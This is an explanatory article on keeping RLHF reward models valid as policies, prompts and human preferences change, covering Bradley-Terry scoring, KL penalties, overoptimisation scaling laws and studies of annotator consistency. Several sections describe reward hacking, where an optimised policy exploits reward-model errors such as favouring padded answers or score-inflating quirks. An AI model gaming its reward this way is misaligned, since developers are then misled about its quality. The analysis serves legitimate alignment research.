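# Keeping reward models valid as human preferences and model outputs change

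## What a reward model is and how it goes out of date

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers, and the scores should predict which answers people prefer. Developers train it on preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. The reward model then stands in for those people during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a language model until its answers score well. RLHF is a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into a chatbot that people want to use.

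A reward model is trained on judgments that particular people made about particular answers at a particular time. After that, the language model may start to write differently, some of those people may change how they judge, and users may ask for things that no annotator saw. The reward model still scores every answer, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the training data still apply.

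### One cycle of RLHF

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a typical training cycle, which starts from a language model that already imitates example answers. Researchers call this model the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt from the policy and show them to an annotator. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" Answer A gives four steps and a warning about bleach, answer B gives a single line about salt, and the annotator picks A. That choice is one preference label, and a training set holds many thousands of them.

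To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring one answer the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that about 69% of people would prefer A.

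Training compares such predictions with the labels. For each labelled pair the loss is

loss = −ln σ(R(winner) − R(loser))

If the annotator picked A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picked B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss, and a surprising label has more effect than an expected one. A vote for A pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.31, and a vote for B pushes them together with a force of 0.69. With 69 votes for A and 31 for B, the pushes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69) and the gap between the scores stays at 0.8, so the size of the gap reflects how much people disagree.

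Only the gap between two scores affects the predicted preference, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every reward model's scores to average zero on the starting policy before comparing them. A rise in average reward after a change of reward model does not, by itself, show that the responses have improved.

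Next, developers train the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. People can't do the scoring at this stage because there are too many answers to judge. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports using 128 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt, so 2,048 answers must be scored at every step.

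Developers usually add a brake. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, in this case the starting policy:

R′(answer) = R(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Take an answer that the policy now writes with 20 times its original probability. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. With β at 0.05, the value that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, chose for their main training runs, the penalty on that answer comes to 0.15, and its score of 1.2 counts as 1.05. Averaging such logarithms over the answers that the policy writes gives the KL divergence. The penalty holds the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model has seen labels. (Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the labels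 themselves.)

### Where learned rewards remain in 2026

Much reinforcement learning now uses rewards that don't depend on people's preferences, so changes in those preferences don't affect them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible, as it often is in mathematics and coding. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's engineers compiled each C++ solution to a set of olympiad-level problems, ran it against tests, and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

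Open-ended helpfulness, tone and fiction mostly lack such a check, so developers still use learned rewards for them. The same Nvidia team used both kinds of reward side by side, then trained a specialist chat model mainly by RLHF, with newly collected preference data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used Bradley-Terry reward models as the main reward for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some developers use their labels for longer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, reuses the RLHF dataset of Nvidia's earlier Nano model.

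The form of the reward model is changing too. Both Nano and Cascade 2 use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped reward models that output only a score and had the policy itself grade answers to hard-to-check tasks, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria) and a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the other models with rubric-like criteria somewhere in their pipelines, though their developers have only partly documented this.

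Rubrics probably reduce the problem of reward models going out of date, but don't remove it. People choose the criteria at one time and may later stop caring about some of them, just as they may change their minds about an answer. The grader also still has to judge any new kinds of output the policy starts to produce, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes strong dependence on the grader's quality as the method's drawback.

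### What "valid" means

A reward model is valid to the extent that it ranks the current policy's answers as the relevant people would rank them today.

A developer has to choose who the relevant people are before any test of validity can mean much. A company with a medical assistant might choose physicians. Nie and colleagues had millions of users to draw on but gave most weight to trained annotators, because user signals such as thumbs-up clicks stayed noisy after heavy filtering.

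"To the extent" also matters, because a reward model can't match every individual label when annotators disagree. On the carpet question, where people split 69 to 31, even a perfect reward model disagrees with 31 of every 100 annotators. A developer who sees 75% agreement therefore needs to know how often two annotators agree with each other before judging that figure.

The definition contains several things that can move. Ackermann and colleagues write the probability of a labelled pair as a product, which in words is:

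P(prompt) × P(policy writes A) × P(policy writes B) × P(people prefer A to B)

Drift is the umbrella word for movement in any of these factors.

### Output shift, preference change and prompt shift

Output shift means that the policy's answers move away from those on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Suppose that the longer answer was always the better one in the training data. The reward model learns to favour longer answers, and the policy optimised against it soon writes answers longer than any the annotators saw, where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues had seen this in practice, when optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that the reward model's errors grow on the kinds of answers that the policy reaches most often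 during optimisation.

Preference change means that people would now give a different label to the same pair of answers. In the carpet example, people might tire of warnings after a year and want the one-liner, so that only 40 in 100 prefer A. The correct gap between the scores would then be ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, but the reward model would still have a gap of +0.8 and predict that 69% prefer A. Its average loss on this pair would rise from 0.62 to 0.85, which is worse than the 0.69 from a coin-flip prediction of 50%.

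Prompt shift occurs when users' requests differ from those in the training data. For example, an assistant's first users might want recipes and polite emails, but a year later a third of users paste in rental contracts. Their preferences haven't changed, and the policy may not have either, but the reward model's training data has no labels for requests about contracts. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by rebuilding one of their training sets from the most recent user traffic at each model update.

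Statisticians have older names for these situations. In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays put. In concept shift the relation itself changes. The input to a reward model's prediction is a prompt together with two answers, so the terms line up like this:

| Kind of drift | What changes | Statistical term | Advances with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shift | which answers the policy writes | covariate shift | training steps |
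| Prompt shift | which requests arrive | covariate shift | the calendar |
| Preference change | which answer people prefer | concept shift | the calendar |

Under covariate shift, the old labels remain true but cover the wrong response pairs, so a developer can keep them and add labels for more relevant pairs. Under concept shift, some of the old labels have become false, and training on more data from the same period makes the reward model more confidently wrong.

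Ackermann and colleagues sensibly assume that no reward model captures people's judgements exactly. A reward model instead learns the best approximation for the answers in its data, and a different approximation would generally be best for other answers. Covariate shift can therefore harm it, though it would not harm a model that was right about every answer.

Prompt shift and output shift are both kinds of covariate shift, but they are also worth distinguishing. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that a reward model's accuracy fell under distribution shift. The model stayed roughly as well calibrated when prompts were unfamiliar, but became overconfident when answers were mildly unfamiliar. The paper is old for this field, but if the pattern holds, developers can't rely on the reward model's uncertainty to reveal the early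 stages of output shift.

The clocks in the table's last column can run at very different speeds. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so that doubling the steps about quadrupled the distance. A reward model can therefore be fresh on Monday and unreliable by Friday if a training run takes place in between. Leave the policy alone and output shift stops. The other two carry on while everyone is on holiday, and a reward model that sat on a shelf for a year can be out of date without having scored a single answer. (The clocks aren't fully independent. Releasing a new policy can itself change what users ask for and what they come to like.)

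### Old test scores and gold reward models

Developers normally hold back some labelled pairs and report how often the reward model picks the response people preferred. If a model scores 80% and neither it nor the test set changes, it will still score 80% next year, even if the policy or people's preferences have changed, so this score can't be used to detect drift.

Accuracy on a fixed test set is a rough guide to how useful a reward model will be in training, even when that accuracy has just been measured. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark and then had each one pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with those results (0.87), but they were less informative about reinforcement learning. In runs with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the weak ones, but decent-to-good models, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5,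 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy, or had trained on different prompts from those in the run. The prompt mismatch is a small-scale example of prompt shift, and the benchmark score did not reflect it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the fact that accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally bad, while some mistakes barely affect training or even help it.

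Tracking a policy's true quality through a training run requires judging its new answers at every stage, and human judges are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model, a larger model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. This let them observe overoptimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while quality as the judges see it stalls or falls. Researchers still use this method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, pairs a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters.

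In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared two kinds of judge on creative writing: those that reason before giving a verdict and those that output only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size, but the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. In one matched pair, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo (a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons) and fell to 501 by step 460, while its counterpart peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a small follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive, so this is weak evidence against reasoning judges as such. It is better evidence that a ranking of judges on fixed answers may not hold as the policy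 changes during training.

A gold model only approximates human judgment. The one in the creative-writing experiments agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but Raychev and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish its reliability on stories from an optimised policy, which the experiment depends on. Gao and colleagues also worry that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to people. For anyone concerned with drift, the bigger limit is that a gold model's preferences are fixed by design. It can reveal output shift at very little expense, but evidence on preference change has to come from people.

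## Why training the policy makes its reward model less accurate

Training a policy on a reward model's scores changes the answers the policy writes, which causes two problems. First, the reward model matches people's judgements less closely on the new answers, which could happen with any change in the answers. Second, the policy comes to favour those new answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model's mistakes influence which answers the policy moves towards.

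### A good fit in the wrong place

Ackermann and colleagues explain the poor fit with an argument that needs neither careless annotators nor a shortage of labels. Suppose that developers collect labels on the first policy's answers and train a reward model on them. As labels accumulate, the reward model approaches the best fit it is capable of on that policy's answers. Call this fit R-old. After some training the policy writes different answers, and the developers now need the best fit on those, R-new. By definition R-new has the lowest possible loss on the new answers, so

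loss of R-old on the new answers ≥ loss of R-new on the new answers

More labels on the first policy's answers only bring the reward model closer to R-old.

In a made-up example, people care only about length. The true scores are 0 for an answer of 100 words, 0.8 for 200, 0.8 for 300 and 0 for 400. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per hundred words. The first policy nearly always writes 100 or 200 words, and 69% of people prefer the longer answer, so the best fit adds 0.8 per hundred words and predicts these preferences perfectly. Training then lengthens the policy's answers to 300 or 400 words. Only 31% of people now prefer the longer answer, but the reward model still predicts 69%. Its average loss is 0.92, while a model that subtracted 0.8 per hundred words would have a loss of 0.62. Even a million more labels on short answers wouldn't correct this, because they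 would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

The gap opens only under two conditions. One is that the policy has changed. If it hasn't, R-old and R-new are the same model, which is typically true only at the first training step. The other is that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. If some setting did, it would have the lowest loss on every set of answers, and enough labels from the first policy would find it. (This relies on the first policy giving every answer at least a tiny probability, as language models do.)

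Getting enough labels can take a lot of them, though. Suppose the reward model in the length example can learn scores that fall after 300 words, but only one in 1,000 of the first policy's answers is that long. Then 10,000 labelled pairs include only about 20 with a long answer. The reward model may still be wrong about long answers, even if it could in principle be right everywhere, but in this case more labels do help.

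Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training, because after the first step each update follows scores fitted to a different policy's answers. Their inequality doesn't give the size of the gap. It also doesn't imply that R-old does worse on the new answers than on the old ones, since a policy could in principle move to answers that are easier to judge. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect that R-old will do worse. They prove, under three conditions, that a step which raises the policy's expected reward also raises the reward model's training loss, after subtracting a KL penalty. Optimisation must expose the reward model's errors, the loss must be sensitive to those errors, and the penalty must not outweigh the effect. The first condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the proof is most useful as a list of conditions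 to check.

Ackermann and colleagues also built a toy version in which an "answer" is a point in a square and the true reward is a wavy surface with many peaks. The starting policy picked points around the centre. The reward model was a neural network with four hidden units, far too small to reproduce the surface. Its accuracy was the share of pairs, drawn from the current policy, that it ranked in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy was good on the starting policy and fell quickly as the policy moved, while the true reward rose at first and then got worse. (Reweighting the old labels towards the new policy's points, a technique called importance weighting, made the reward model more accurate there.)

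A reward model with four hidden units is certain to be misspecified, so the toy example illustrates the mechanism but gives little idea of how strong it is in a model with billions of parameters. Part of such a fall in accuracy can also come from harder pairs, because a policy that has narrowed its range produces answers of more similar quality. Measured accuracy can even collapse without any real decline. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) showed this for a checker that judged one requirement perfectly, when nearly all of the improved policy's remaining failures were of another kind.

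### The curves of 2022

The first careful measurements in language models came from Gao and colleagues, with the gold reward model in place of human judges. They optimised against the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the picked answers still differ from typical ones, with a KL divergence of

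KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That comes to 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

In both formulas, α sets how steeply quality rises at first and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. (The strength of the KL penalty is also written β, but the two are unrelated.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

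Larger reward models had a smaller β, as one would expect if they are less misspecified. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as much data helped considerably, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one.

This result is compatible with that of Ackermann and colleagues. Some of a reward model's error comes from having too few labels, and some comes from being fitted to outputs that differ from those the policy now produces. More labels from the policy that produced those earlier outputs reduce the first kind of error but not the second. The 2022 experiments don't separate the two kinds of error.

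### What later work has confirmed and corrected

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits well for methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of gold scores. However, a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the result is only weak evidence for the logarithmic term.

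Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives one in which the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. To test how the gain depends on M, the researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached. The square root of ln M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in those peak scores.

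If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 40%. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with ln M, so doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 more KL divergence. The researchers reranked and reweighted a fixed policy's answers and didn't train a policy, so the budget rule still needs testing in real RLHF runs. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as its square root.

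Newer results disagree most with older ones about policy size. In 2022, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But in the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, larger policies peaked much earlier when the judge reasoned before its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. With answer-only judges, larger policies simply reached higher ratings. The runs don't establish why, but the old stopping point may not be safe when a developer switches to a bigger policy.

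Making the judge larger helped in these experiments even when it was already bigger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 Elo with an answer-only judge of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The gold ratings are somewhat suspect, though, because 94% of the stories from the policy's peak with the equal-size judge opened with the same line, which human readers would presumably have noticed.

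Not every run shows overoptimisation. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a small policy for 100 steps on questions with an answer key, with rewards from a judge whose probabilities they had calibrated. They compared the reward with the key on all 25,600 sampled answers, and average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout. The test was mild because in 57% of the answer groups all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from and probably limited how much it changed. Fresh labels also help, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that a little overoptimisation persisted after four rounds of new labels.

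### How selection favours overrated answers

Suppose that a policy writes four answers to one prompt and that the reward model's errors on them average zero:

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | +0.8 | 1.1 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Best-of-4 picks C because of the error. C's quality is 0.3, lower than the 0.45 a random pick would average.

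The table shows an exaggerated case. When errors are pure noise, selection still improves quality on average, but by less than the scores indicate. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.118 × 1.766 = 1.97. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and on average it makes up the same share of the winning score, which is 1.58. The remaining 0.39 is overrating.

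*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula:

expected overrating = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variance that is real (0.8), σ is the standard deviation of the scores (1.118), and κ is the expected position of the best draw (1.766).

Choosing answers by their score favors those the reward model scores too high, so errors that would otherwise average zero become an upward bias. Ordinary distribution shift doesn't have this effect. If the answers had changed because the company asked for a friendlier tone, these errors would still average zero.

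However, noise alone can't explain why Gao and colleagues' curves eventually fall. In the example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average quality of 2.90 and an overrating of 0.72. Both figures have gone up, so more selection still improves quality. Gao and colleagues infer that something else causes the fall, most likely a weaker link between score and quality on answers unlike the training data.

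Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set can lower quality, for instance, when scores vary more for bad answers than for good ones, a case that *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses. Suppose scores are normally distributed and half of a policy's answers are right, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong half have scores averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers raises the share of right ones from 50% to 59%. But among answers that score above 4, wrong ones outnumber right ones by 17 to 1, and the top score among 100 answers exceeds 4 about 70% of the time, so the answer picked from 100 is usually wrong.

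Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection at every step. Each update makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the next batch comes from a policy that is already more likely to produce answers the reward model overrates.

A reward model's accuracy on old answers is little guarantee that it will judge a newly trained policy's answers well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model used to choose treatments is accurate and calibrated on its data, but none of the chosen treatment's predicted benefit is real. The data are sparse where the model's optimum lies. Raychev and colleagues found a milder problem with a reasoning judge. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed test set trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

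### What a KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow the reward model's scores, right or wrong. In theory, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), where β is the penalty's strength, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two equally good answers start out equally probable and the reward model overrates one by 0.15, a β of 0.05 makes the overrated answer e³, or about 20, times as probable as the other. A β of 0.5 makes it only 1.35 times as probable, but a real advantage of 0.15 would then have equally little effect.

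Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty held the policy at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping the run sooner, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Holding the policy too early on the curve limits quality. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the corresponding setting in their training method from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo.

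*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether the KL penalty gives any guarantee depends on how common extreme errors are in the reward model. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme ones are very rare), weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, assuming quality has no ceiling. If errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no better than it.

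Suppose one answer in 100,000 contains a quirk that adds 1,000 to its score, and the policy learns to write such answers once in 1,000. The average reward rises by about 1. The KL divergence is only 0.0036, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.0002. The other 999 answers in every 1,000 are unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but both are small and old by now. The guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't. In the length example they certainly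 aren't, since the overrating grows as the answers get worse. Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case but not ordinary overrating.

The penalty does nothing about prompt shift or preference change, because it measures only how far the policy has moved.

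## How quickly human preferences change

Developers can measure how quickly human preferences change but can't control it. A useful measure is the percentage of labels that would change if people labelled the same pairs of answers again after a week, a month or a year. Most published rates come from related tasks, such as spotting offensive language or choosing which patient should receive a kidney. All of them include a good deal of inconsistency, where people give different labels even though their preferences haven't changed.

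### The noise floor

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, even if they haven't changed their minds. A difference between two surveys is therefore evidence that preferences changed only if it is larger than this inconsistency would produce.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the measurement closest to reward-model data. It tested whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They chose the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". With so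 few pairs, the 68% could easily be off by 10 points.

A longer gap gave a similar result. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. Overall, 74% of the labels matched, ranging from 69% for sentiment to 80.5% for anaphora (deciding whether an expression refers to something). The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so consistency would probably be higher on ordinary texts. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless workers can't explain the result.

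Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger test. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions went against their own usual choice about 6% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 20% on the hardest. (About 1,400 people had started, and those who stayed may well be steadier than those who left.)

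Those figures aren't directly comparable to the 68% agreement in the chatbot study because they count something different. Someone who goes against their usual choice 20% of the time will give two different answers when asked the same question twice with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, which is the same rate of disagreement as in the chatbot study.

This much noise can coexist with perfectly steady totals. Suppose that 100 people compare answers A and B on two occasions, that nobody's preference changes, and that each label goes against the person's own preference one time in five. The expected counts could look like this:

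| | Second time: A | Second time: B |
|---|---|---|
| First time: A | 53 | 16 |
| First time: B | 16 | 15 |

In both rounds 69 people pick A, yet 32 people have switched. So it is not unusual for a developer who relabels old pairs to find that a third of the labels have changed. More switching in one direction than in the other would be better evidence that preferences have changed, but chance alone can make the numbers switching each way differ by up to 11 in 19 out of 20 repeats of this exercise.

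The repeated ratings in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) do not establish the drift stated in its title. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true change may well be zero. Individual scores varied so much that one person's score would have to change by 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise.

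The repeated idea also helped Zhang and colleagues check whether higher scores meant better ideas. They tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose new AI-generated ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 higher than the first batch, but the repeated idea, which had not changed, gained 0.44. After they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The interval is wide enough to include a real improvement because the correction depends on a single repeated idea per person.

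If people disagree more with their earlier answers as the gap between them grows, that looks like a sign of real change. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which consistency fell as the gap lengthened, one covering minutes to days and the other a week to a month. In the kidney study, models fitted to one person's choices in different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (the correlation between agreement and gap was −0.12). Zhang and colleagues found no effect of the gap.

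Memory could also explain the early growth in how often people change their answers. After ten minutes, people can repeat an answer because they remember giving it, but after a month most have forgotten it. A noise floor measured on the same afternoon is therefore too low for judging changes over a year, and one measured after two or three weeks is a fairer baseline.

Some labels don't reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, because people give them to be cooperative and not because they hold a view.

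Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 inconsistent repeats as non-attitudes. In another 14, people seemed to be forming a judgement on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive. The researchers had selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the split is weak evidence about labels in general. Still, leaving out pairs that nobody could care about may be an easy way to reduce label noise. Consistency also depends on the question asked. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found annotators highly consistent when they rated how similar two responses were, even after a substantial delay and with the order reversed.

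### Judges who revise their criteria

Standards can also change while people grade outputs, sometimes within minutes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this. In its study, nine participants graded a language model's attempts to extract names of people, companies and other entities from tweets, and also chose the criteria for checking them. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of failure they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first marked down any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns.

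One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Labels can therefore lag behind opinions, and high agreement over time may partly reflect people sticking to a rule they no longer believe in.

The participants changed their criteria to suit the outputs they saw. In RLHF, a change in outputs can therefore change preferences. Annotators who have only seen short answers may not know what they think of padding until the policy starts padding its answers. However, the study had only nine participants, who were still working out their criteria, so we can't tell from it how often this happens among trained annotators with written guidelines.

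Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, followed 25 people through a whole labelling project. The group included psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, who looked for 20 persuasion techniques in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On average, 65% of the technique labels survived. (With 20 techniques to choose from, and several allowed per text, this figure isn't comparable with 68% on a choice between two answers.)

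The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators used "labeling" 46% more often the second time and "liking" 25% less often. The most common substitution was from "liking" to "labeling". Random errors should mostly cancel out, so this is decent evidence that the annotators had changed how they used the terms. It isn't conclusive, because among 20 techniques the largest changes will always look striking, even if they are due to chance.

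Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators had become more competent. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, 30 labelled examples and tested how well it predicted labels from the middle of the project. Its overlap score was 0.536 when the examples came from the final round and 0.521 when they came from the first. However, the annotators had attended a calibration session after the first round, so the higher score may reflect conventions shared by the middle and final labels rather than better labels. The explanation hardly matters for a reward model, because in either case the earliest labels follow somewhat different rules from the latest, and training treats them as one set.

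Changes in criteria can continue over months. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed much the same sequence of functions as the old ones but started one step apart, a pattern that random error is unlikely to produce. The study had only one reader, and Sumerian myths are very different from chatbot answers.

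The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gradually got used to the criteria for judging chatbot answers over two rounds, without necessarily becoming more accurate, and often confused one criterion with another. But the Duke researchers, who scored ideas on eight listed dimensions such as originality and clarity, showed no significant change in how much each dimension counted towards their overall score. This may be because experienced judges with a fixed list have less left to work out.

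The kidney study shows how hard it can be to interpret even a real change. In two groups totaling 196 of the 404 participants, people came to rely more heavily on the patient feature that mattered most to them. They may have been making up their minds, which would make their later choices the better guide, or getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would favor the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone aren't enough to tell which happened, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

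They also found that in three of four tests on the 153 least steady participants, a preference model trained on one session's choices made more errors on sessions further from that one. So such a model can lose accuracy within two weeks, at least for people whose preferences are already unsteady. Growing fatigue could produce the same pattern.

### Weeks of using AI

People's opinions of a chatbot change as they use it, though not always in the same direction. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition found the chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. Users of *PAIR* (2026), an agent designed to respond to people's emotions, rated its helpfulness at 4.94 on average in the first week and 5.14 in the second. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis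 in which 118 people chatted with a bot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. Current chatbots converse far better than Mitsuku did, so the newer results are probably the better guide.

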